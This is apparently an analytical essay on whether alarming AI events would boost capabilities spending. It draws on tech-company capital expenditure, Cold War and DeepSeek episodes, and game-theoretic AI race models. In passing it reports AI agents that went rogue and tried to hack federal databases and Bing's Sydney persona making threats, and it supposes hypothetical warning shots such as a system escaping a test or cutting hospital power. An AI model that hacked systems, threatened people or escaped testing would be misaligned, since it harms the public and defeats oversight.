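Meta's plans are the clearest evidence of spending that ChatGPT did not cause. In October 2022, a month before the release, Meta (2022) told investors to expect capital expenditure of $34–39bn in 2023 and attributed "substantially all" of the growth to AI capacity. It then spent $28.1bn, as it was cutting costs for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. A firm's plans can change this much in a year, so the October plan is a poor counterfactual. Using it as one would imply that ChatGPT lowered Meta's spending, which is hard to believe.

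A better estimate would account for the delay before spending rises, since data centres take years to plan. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) says the 2024 spending had "been in process for years", and Anthropic's filing refers to computing capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The same interval after ChatGPT's release runs from late 2023 to May 2024. Google's spending began to climb at about then, with over a third of its 2023 total falling in the last quarter. Microsoft's spending rose earlier, as one would expect of the company that hosted ChatGPT. The flat year therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from ChatGPT, but a delay long enough to explain that year also leaves time for other causes to have affected spending.

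One of them is Google's ageing equipment. The company used to replace its servers every four years, and Fitzgerald had expected the next round to push its spending above $48bn in 2022, but that round never came. Some of the $52.5bn that Google spent in 2024 may therefore have paid for ordinary servers it would have bought anyway. Large companies also had unusual amounts of cash to spend. S&P Global (2026) reports that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital projects, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.

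Comparing Microsoft with its own past is cleaner. Its capital expenditure had stayed at 13–14% of revenue for years, then rose by about four percentage points in 2023. Fitzgerald treats the difference as AI spending and estimates it at about $9bn, or 22% of that year's capital expenditure, which would mean Microsoft spent about 1.3 times what it otherwise would have. Much of that capacity served ChatGPT's users, so spending on new models rose by less.

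Companies that AI hardly affected can show whether spending rose across the whole economy. American mobile operators are a reasonable choice, since they too build costly networks and face the same interest rates. AT&T and Verizon together spent $42.7bn in 2022. In 2024 those two and T-Mobile combined spent less than Google's $52.5bn, so the three operators' spending grew by at most 23%, even if T-Mobile had spent nothing in 2022. The four technology companies' spending grew by 58%. Their share of capital expenditure in the S&P 500, together with Oracle's, also rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global.

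These comparisons make it very likely that AI, rather than low interest rates or general optimism, drove the boom, but they can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other AI news. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks the cloud industry, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". He is right about the dates, but they would also fit if GPT-4 or the first large sales had started the boom.

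### Fear of a rival and hope of profit

Whether a warning event would have a similar effect depends on why the companies spent. Google changed its product plans almost immediately after its alarm in December 2022, but its infrastructure budget stayed flat for a year. When the budget rose, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, told investors that the increase reflected the "long-term growth opportunities" in AI, S&P Global reported. Executives have an obvious reason to talk to shareholders about opportunity, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a point of denying a code red. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what frightened them, though better evidence of which reasons shareholders will accept.

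Amazon's statements show the same preference. In 2023 it expected lower spending on warehouses and transport to outweigh increases elsewhere, according to S&P Global (2023). By October 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was defending a much larger budget as "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and forecasting that AWS would grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by Amazon or Google when they reported their results that quarter.

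Fear still motivates some of the spending. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI because Google's Gemini models were catching up, three years after Pichai's alarm over ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). But Google feared losing its search business in 2022, and a company that spends to protect its profits is also spending for profit. Fear and profit differ as motives mainly in how urgent the spending feels. An event that left every company's expected income unchanged would do little to strengthen either motive.

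Revenue has grown quickly enough to sustain that expectation. Anthropic's rose from $1.16bn in the first half of 2025 to $16.29bn in the first half of 2026, a fourteenfold increase, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold. The generative AI industry had annualised revenue of about $175bn by June 2026, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the laboratories' current profits, so lenders or investors must fund them in expectation of future income.

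Investors distinguish between companies by whether they expect them to profit from AI. When the large technology firms reported their results in April 2026, all of them signalled heavy spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell sharply because of its plans, while Alphabet's and Amazon's rose on strong growth in their cloud businesses. Private AI investment also differed by region. In 2025 it grew by 160% in the United States and by 7% in Europe, although European investors could use ChatGPT as easily as American ones. The money evidently went to places with companies that investors expected to profit from the demonstration, rather than everywhere investors had seen it.

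By November 2026 many investors doubted that the returns would come. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The four companies and Oracle had just spent $230.4bn in a quarter, $31.8bn more than their operating cash flow, and only Microsoft's cash flow had covered its spending.

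Fund managers were worried about the payoff although AI had not become less impressive, which is what one would expect if investors respond more to returns than to news of AI's power. Their doubts may prove wrong or have no effect. The companies were forecasting further spending increases for 2027, and none of the 180 technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. Google alone had committed to buy $924bn of equipment, capacity and other supplies in future years, so even a sudden change of plan would take time to affect its spending.

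### A product, a warning or both

People can reasonably object that ChatGPT was a successful product, so its release shows little about the effect of warnings. An AI system that escapes from a test or helps someone attack a power station gives customers nothing to buy, and it may bring lawsuits and new rules. If capabilities spending rose after 2022 because companies expected sales, we should not expect it to rise the same way after an alarming event that promises no sales.

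The usual reply is that one event can be both a commercial demonstration and a warning. ChatGPT's ability to write fluent answers on almost any subject attracted customers and also worried critics. It persuaded many people that AI would soon be powerful, which is enough to make it a warning event. Some of them were frightened as well as impressed, and public appeals for caution and new government safety institutes followed within a year.

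That reply is correct about ChatGPT, but it supports the larger objection to warning events less than it seems to. An event can be both a warning and a commercial success, yet attract investment only because of the success. Investors who had never thought about the dangers would have had the same reasons to buy shares in Nvidia. Other alarming events should therefore attract capabilities spending to the extent that they reveal an ability somebody will pay for. A model that finds security flaws clearly has such an ability, because banks and software companies will pay to find the flaws first.

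In February 2023, during the ChatGPT boom, Bing's Sydney persona made threats, a small warning that revealed no capability companies could sell. The threats did not deter Microsoft, which raised its capital expenditure by 45% that year. There is no sign that they attracted the spending either, since Microsoft had made its $10bn commitment to OpenAI the month before.

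## A rival's demonstration and national security

Companies raised their AI budgets after ChatGPT largely because they expected customers to pay, but a government can spend heavily without expecting revenue. A defence ministry only has to persuade a legislature that a rival might gain a dangerous advantage. When the rival demonstrates a new capability, the ministry learns that it is possible and that another country is closer to having it. The ministry may then build a weapon it would prefer nobody to have, because it most fears that only the other side will have one. Game theorists have modelled when this reasoning holds, and four episodes since 1949 can help check how often it has changed spending. Budget growth after a rival's advance proves little by itself, since officials may have planned it already or may be reacting to something else.

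### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. President Harry Truman told the public on 23 September. American physicists had discussed a far more powerful hydrogen bomb since 1942 but had not made it a priority. Within weeks of the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), were pressing for an all-out effort to build one.

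The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed them. They thought the existing atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack, and most of them hoped that American restraint would set an example. Three of the five commissioners also voted against. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. By most accounts he asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice.

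Historians rarely get such direct evidence that a rival's advance caused a decision. The Soviet test determined which weapon the Americans built, but its effect on spending is less clear, because much of the money came because of the Korean War, which began in June 1950. The AEC's yearly spending roughly tripled, from a little over half a billion dollars in fiscal 1950 to about $1.8bn in fiscal 1953, but the military had asked for more bomb production before the Soviet test. Even after the test, Truman held his request for the whole defence budget to about $13bn. Defence spending nearly quadrupled only after North Korea invaded the South.

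Civil defence received far less money than weapons did. Truman asked Congress for about $1.5bn for civil defence between 1951 and 1953, and Congress approved roughly a tenth of it. The same fear lay behind the requests for both, so the objection to warning events predicts this result. The comparison with AI is loose, because shelters protect people from an enemy's bombs, while most AI safety work guards against a developer's own systems.

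The example the advisers hoped to set would probably have failed. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America, and Congress reacted quickly. It gave the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, $134m for fiscal 1959, nearly $100m more than the year before. In 1958 it also created the space agency NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1bn for student loans and for teaching science and languages.

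The science foundation's budget is the clearest evidence in any of these cases, because it more than tripled in one year and little else explains the jump. The education money was partly the result of earlier preparation. Officials had drafted a scholarship scheme before the launch, and earlier bills for federal aid to schools had failed in Congress.

Much of NASA's growth had causes other than Sputnik. The United States had already announced its own satellite project in 1955, and NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees, so part of its early budget was not new spending. Its spending rose from $145m in fiscal 1959 to $744m in fiscal 1961, and then to $5.9bn in fiscal 1966. Most of the rise after 1961 paid for the Moon programme. Dwight Eisenhower, who was president when Sputnik flew, had declined to fund a Moon landing. John F. Kennedy proposed one in May 1961,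 weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into space.

The government again favoured weapons over protection. A panel that Eisenhower had appointed before the launch recommended in November 1957 that he build more missiles and spend about $25bn on fallout shelters. He rejected most of the shelters, while the missile programmes grew. The fear behind the missile build-up turned out to be mistaken. American politicians spoke of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, but by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had.

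### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, 3–0. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

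The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) and wrote that more than 280 million Chinese people had watched the match against Lee Sedol. Two professors who had advised the government on AI said something similar to the New York Times. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering had begun studying national AI strategy in 2015, before either match, and ministries had published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, too soon after the first match for it to have had much influence. The Obama administration's AI research strategy of October 2016 also gave Chinese officials something to compete with. AlphaGo probably won the plan more attention from senior leaders and may have hastened it, but the government would very likely have produced some plan without AlphaGo.

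The plan's target of 1 trillion yuan, then about $150bn, for the size of China's core AI industry in 2030 is a goal for sales, though writers often treat the plan's sums as spending. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019) that the Chinese government spent between $2bn and $8.4bn on AI research and development in 2018, much less than many American commentators had supposed. Nobody has a comparable figure for 2015, so it is unknown how much AlphaGo raised capabilities spending. The plan also called for AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing safety by 2025, so a response to a rival can include some public oversight.

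### DeepSeek and the order of events

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost only $5.6m, excluding earlier research. Several of that winter's spending announcements came too early to be reactions to R1, though people often list them as such.

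| Date in 2025 | Announcement or event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | China sets up a national AI investment fund | 60bn yuan ($8bn) |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a data-centre venture | $500bn over four years |
| 24 January | Meta forecasts its capital expenditure for 2025 | $60–65bn |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17% | about $590bn of market value |
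| 9 February | France announces private AI investments | €109bn |
| 11 February | The European Commission announces InvestAI | €200bn |
| 24 February | Alibaba announces spending on cloud computing and AI | 380bn yuan ($53bn) over three years |
| 6 March | China announces a state fund for new technology | 1 trillion yuan ($138bn) over 20 years |

Stargate's partners announced it one day after R1 appeared and six days before the market shock, so it cannot have been a response to the shock. They also could not have arranged it in a day, and builders were already working on its first site in Texas. Meta's forecast also preceded the shock.

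Stock market investors first took R1 as a sign that AI might need fewer chips, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. DeepSeek was an unusual warning because it showed both that a rival was close and that catching up might be cheap. The large companies kept to their plans anyway. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta increased their combined capital expenditure by 62% in 2024. The same growth in 2025 would have brought it to about $406bn, and they spent $416bn. On that crude comparison, everything new in 2025, including DeepSeek, raised their spending by about 2%. The true effect could be larger if growth would otherwise have slowed, as such rapid growth usually does.

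President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call on the day of the market fall, but no emergency appropriation followed. He had already ordered a national AI plan on 23 January, before the shock. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) says the resulting plan identifies nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up American AI. Many of these actions remove rules or open markets, which can help developers without appearing in any budget.

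In Europe, leaders announced their sums at a summit that the French government had scheduled months earlier. President Emmanuel Macron compared the €109bn to Stargate, so he was answering an American announcement at least as much as a Chinese model. InvestAI's €200bn included €150bn of private pledges.

China's case is different again because DeepSeek was a domestic success there. Alibaba promised to spend more in three years than it had in the previous ten, and investors' new enthusiasm for Chinese AI surely made that easier to announce. But Alibaba's capital expenditure had already risen by about 80% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The state fund covers quantum technology and energy storage as well as AI. DeepSeek is the most likely cause of the size and timing of the Chinese announcements, though nobody has shown how much it affected them.

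### American programmes and defence budgets

The most explicit American proposal for a government-backed race to AGI came before DeepSeek's success. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first, with multiyear contracts for leading AI companies. The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project made the proposal famous, but the recommendation committed no money. In 2021 another advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had urged Congress to raise civilian AI research funding to $32bn a year by 2026, but in 2024 it was still roughly $3bn.

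Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025, which applies AI to scientific research, also invoked the Manhattan Project. It began without a defined budget, but in July 2026 the White House pledged $5bn (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, so the mission moves money from other science to AI. The $5bn is also less than 1% of what the four technology companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026, and much of it will pay for using AI rather than making models more capable.

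Defence requests are far larger. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes a request of $54.6bn for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them. That is about 240 times the $225.9m the group received the year before. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration also wants $46bn for government-owned AI infrastructure, which fits the definition of capabilities spending better than drones do.

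Congress has not granted these sums. All but $1bn of the drone money, and the whole $46bn, depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still pushing for the package, which many lawmakers had yet to support, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reports. The Senate's defence bill instead offers the autonomous warfare group an additional $3bn, more than thirteen times its previous budget but a small fraction of the request. Congress has to settle the matter by 11 December 2026, when temporary government funding runs out, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*.

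No single AI event explains the drone request. The Pentagon published it in April 2026, months before the Hugging Face hack, and officials prepare such budgets long in advance. The group grew out of Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists reasons for higher defence spending that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, short stocks of munitions, and lessons from recent battlefields. Rivalry with China clearly matters, but it is ongoing, and a new Chinese model probably changes such a budget only slightly.

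### The Super Intelligence Force

A government can describe its response to an AI scare in terms of a race, as the United States did when it set up a task force in October 2026. Trump had announced plans for an "AI Force" in September, after AI agents had gone rogue and tried to hack federal databases, according to the CNN report in WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). On 4 October he named its leaders and called it the "Super Intelligence Force", because he wants "super intelligence" to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first stated purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in the technology, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

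Neither Trump's announcement nor the press reports of the force's charter mention a budget, and its leaders already hold other government posts. The charter calls for recommendations to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Unless Congress or an agency assigns it money, the force will require little beyond its members' and staff's time.

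The White House AI task force's main product will be a report. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, its charter was adopted on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the force leads to any spending, some of it may go to public oversight, which counts as safety spending. But the charter also requires the force to prevent overregulation, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering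 AI*, describes the force as relying on current law to make companies behave responsibly.

Much of the other activity under the new name also involves no new money, so counting every renamed office as new capabilities spending would overstate the increase. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but its head said that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Military investment in the office's main software platform, Maven, has surged during 2026, but Vincent attributes this largely to an internal directive to make Maven a permanent programme. The Justice Department started a task force in November to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence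 Task Force* (2026).

### Safety as a reason to hurry

Clayton cites concern about AI's dangers as a reason to develop it quickly. Coming first, he said, "will better enable us to address those risks on behalf of the American people". An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) similarly promises a cybersecurity effort that enhances both national security and "global AI dominance". Someone who accepts this reasoning can treat any warning about AI as a reason to build it faster.

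Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, had already argued that AI companies and organisations concerned with AI safety were using safety language in this way. They point out that engineers who build nuclear plants or aircraft controls first need to know how much risk society will accept. Chauncey Starr, a founder of that discipline, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now make that decision themselves, invoking a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify quick military adoption of systems that would fail the older standards. They say developers also weaken the meaning of borrowed terms such as "safety case", which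 in engineering is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and expect it to make American defences easier to attack.

If they are right, the safety ratio can rise while protection gets worse. A company that tests a model to help an army adopt it sooner may report the testing as safety spending, even though it increases the number of dangerous uses. Starr worked out his limits during the nuclear arms race, which also weakens the assumption that a race must erode safety.

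The paper's account of who does this is too broad, since many people who warn of existential risk want governments to slow AI down and don't want it in weapons. The paper also relies on AI's poor performance in military use, which is a weaker argument now that AI agents can hack into companies unaided. Its demand for an agreed limit on failures is still sound, because a very capable system that rarely fails can do enormous harm when it does.

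In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who said AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He says they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or for drones without human control. Hegseth then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that claims about AI's power had made Hegseth more eager for the technology.

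Marcus offers little evidence about Hegseth's motives, and says only that the hype was "perhaps" part of the explanation. A defence secretary who wants surveillance tools and autonomous drones can see what the models do without reading forecasts of AGI. Marcus also assumes that the forecasts were badly exaggerated, which is much harder to defend after the advances of 2026. His causal claim doesn't need that assumption, since accurate warnings could make a government want AI just as much. The industry's own history supports the claim better. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI.

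A common reply is that the warnings long predate the companies. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet remembers about twenty people near San Francisco worrying about AI risk in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded, six before OpenAI and twelve before Anthropic. In a 2016 survey led by the blogger, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This history refutes the claim that executives invented the danger to sell their products. It doesn't answer Marcus, who objects to the effect of the warnings rather than their origin. The early dates even support his argument, because people who later founded or funded the companies had time to hear the warnings. One reader of the post accepted the history but thought that executives might still be using the warnings to advertise.

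### The disputed race, and arms control after Cuba

Marcus also thinks that people overplay the race with China, since both countries will have their own language models whatever happens. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the comparison with nuclear weapons because, they argue, AI is a way of supporting or automating decisions rather than a weapon itself. Chinese policy gives some support to these doubts. A State Council plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy and sets a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, but it sets no date for AGI. However, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named AGI as their goal.

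Americans who do believe the US is in a race with China disagree about how to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would see it coming and might sabotage it. Trump tells executives that America has "a very big lead" (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*) and opposes new regulation in order to keep it. If a large lead and a narrow one both count as reasons to hurry, news about China will not change the policy much. As with the missile gap, a government that believes it is in a race will spend on it even if its rival is not competing.

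Fear between rivals has also produced restraint. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, but the crisis made both leaders more willing to settle.

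American defence spending barely moved after the Cuban missile crisis. It was about $52bn in fiscal 1962, $55bn in fiscal 1964 and $51bn in fiscal 1965, before the Vietnam War raised it again. So a frightening event between armed rivals need not start a spending boom. The crisis revealed no weapon that the Americans lacked, and both sides feared the same outcome. An AI accident that alarmed Washington and Beijing equally might have a similar effect, whereas a Chinese breakthrough would be more like Sputnik.

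The Soviet Union, however, had backed down in public and had far fewer long-range missiles. It reacted by expanding its arsenal from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to more than a thousand by the end of the decade, partly through programmes begun before the crisis. The test ban let both countries keep testing underground, and they did not agree to limit their missile numbers until 1972.

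## Why greater fear may not slow a race: the formal models

People who hope for a warning event usually expect frightened developers to slow down. Game theorists have tried to work out when fear of a shared disaster makes rivals hold back, as it partly did after the Cuban missile crisis. The financial economist David Tan argues that developers won't slow down, however terrible the disaster looks, because it would hurt them just as much if a rival caused it. Other researchers have modelled similar races and found that enough fear can make restraint stable.

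### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and if it fails, the result is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

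If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

The model always gives disaster a value of 0, so it has no separate measure of how bad disaster would be. But a worse disaster makes losing to a rival seem less bad by comparison, which is equivalent to lower enmity (e). If a team values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and disaster at −D, then e = 1/(1 + D). Raising D from 0 to 1 halves e. Two teams then choose full safety, and with five teams the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. Fear reduces the risk in this model because each team controls the safety of the AI it might release.

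A warning event may also reveal how capable each team is, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the original values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when everyone's capability becomes public, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. If the same event also raised D from 0 to 1, the chance would be about 42%, so in this example the added fear lowers the risk by more than the information raises it.

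### How the disaster cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, considers two sides that are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which has probability p. Deploying it costs the leader I, and the follower receives a share s of the value. If the AGI is unsafe, each side suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

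Leader: (1 − s)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: spV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same for both, since an uncontrolled AGI would harm everyone no matter who built it. A side that expects its rival to deploy has to choose between leading and following, so it looks at the difference between the two payoffs:

Leader − follower = (1 − 2s)pV − I

D has dropped out. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/((1 − 2s)p), which Tan calls the preemption threshold.

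If nobody deploys, each side's payoff is 0. Deploying first is better than that only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be above (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − s)p). D remains in this survival threshold because there is no disaster if nobody deploys. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. In it, each side would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though it expects a negative payoff from deploying.

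Suppose that I is 1, s is 0 and p is 0.5. The preemption threshold is 2 whatever D is. The survival threshold is 12 if D is 10, and 22 if D is 20. An AGI worth 5 is in the suicide region in both cases, with these payoffs for each side:

| AGI worth 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −3.5 | −8.5 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −5 | −10 |
| Neither side deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is 1.5 better than following in both columns. A warning event that doubled the feared loss would make the race look much worse to both sides, but neither would have a new reason to drop out as long as it expected the other to go ahead.

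Tan stresses that the suicide region widens as D grows, and sees this as consistent with the US and China speeding up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were raising the alarm. But only the region's upper edge moves, so nobody deploys at a lower value than before, and the model does not predict that greater fear alone will cause acceleration.

The model does predict acceleration if each side thinks it is the safer one. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45. Following now carries a larger risk of disaster than leading, so D no longer cancels out. With s at 0, the preemption threshold becomes (I − D × (own p − rival's p))/own p, which is 1 when D is 10 and 0 when D is 20. At a threshold of 0, a side would deploy an AGI of no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying one it believes is slightly more dangerous. Both sides can believe they are safer,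 though at most one can be right. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified taking part in the race on such grounds.

### What people learn from the event

Tan concludes that a warning shot is unlikely to have a decisive effect on the race unless it changes the payoffs. Tan's examples of warning shots include a trading agent that sets off a market crash and a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid. Tan expects such events to make people raise their estimate of D. But people could just as easily learn from them that AI is harder to control than they had thought, which would lower p and change the conclusion.

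| What people learn | Change in the model | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster would be worse | D rises from 10 to 20 | stays at 2 |
| The same, when each side thinks itself safer | D rises from 10 to 20 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| All AGI is less likely to be safe | p falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | rises from 2 to 4 |
| Only the rival's AGI is less safe (D = 10) | rival's p falls from 0.5 to 0.45 | falls from 2 to 1 |
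| Only one's own AGI is less safe (D = 10) | own p falls from 0.5 to 0.45 | rises from 2 to 3.3 |
| The follower gets a share of the value | s rises from 0 to 0.25 | rises from 2 to 4 |

When p falls for everyone, the threshold rises because each developer is less likely to end up with a working AGI and so has less to gain from being first. An AGI worth 3 would have given both sides reason to race before the event but not after it.

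A lower p does little to make developers wait if AGI is worth far more than it costs to deploy. Leading remains better than following until p falls below 0.1 at a value of 10, or below 0.01 at a value of 100. Developers that expect AGI to transform the economy would therefore need to lose almost all confidence that they could control it before the lower p alone made them wait.

The same accident can also have opposite effects on two companies. The one whose system failed may lose confidence in its methods and deploy more slowly, while a competitor may decide that the company was careless and speed up to beat it.

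Tan's equations also make the objection to warning events precise. News of danger can change D, but D cancels out of the incentive to deploy first, so an event that also raises V by showing AGI's power can strengthen that incentive. If an event convinces both sides that AGI would be twice as valuable and twice as destructive, deploying first becomes more attractive. If they conclude that AGI is twice as valuable but half as likely to be safe, pV and the incentive to go first stay the same. An event that shows followers can catch up cheaply, as DeepSeek's model seemed to, is evidence for a higher s and so weakens the race.

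### Timing and budgets

The two sides in Tan's model choose only when to deploy. The value of AGI changes randomly, and neither side can raise it by spending more. The chance that AGI is safe depends only on how long the two sides wait: p = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is time and λ is a fixed rate of learning. Because the model has no capabilities or safety budget, it cannot show whether a warning event would lower the safety ratio. At most, it supports the narrower claim that fear would not delay deployment.

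The same payoffs suggest that warnings could still raise safety spending if a developer can buy safety without losing time. With s at 0, the leader's payoff rises by (V + D)/100 for every percentage point added to p. For an AGI worth 5, that is 0.15 if D is 10 and 0.25 if D is 20. Doubling the feared loss therefore raises what the leader would pay for a little more safety by two thirds, even though it doesn't change when the leader deploys. The follower would also pay up to 0.20 instead of 0.10 to make the leader's AGI a percentage point safer, which gives rivals a reason to share safety research.

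There are two reasons for caution. Tan reports a preliminary analysis in which the sides choose how much to invest in safety. If one side invests more, it has grounds to think itself safer and so has the stronger motive to deploy first. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner, who find that people who expect a catastrophe discount the future more heavily and so invest less in preventing it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses budgets more directly, because the firms in its model divide resources between speed and safety. In this model too, firms race towards an AGI with negative expected value, in this case when the market is above a critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, which is what people who object to warning events fear from extra investment. But a faster race is not always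 more dangerous, because the effect of those resources on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical market size.

### When both sides can hold back

Each side in Tan's suicide region would be better off if neither deployed. When the AGI is worth 5, a side that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and −3.5 by deploying, so it waits. Raising D to 20 makes deploying even worse. Tan's result therefore depends on each side expecting the other to deploy.

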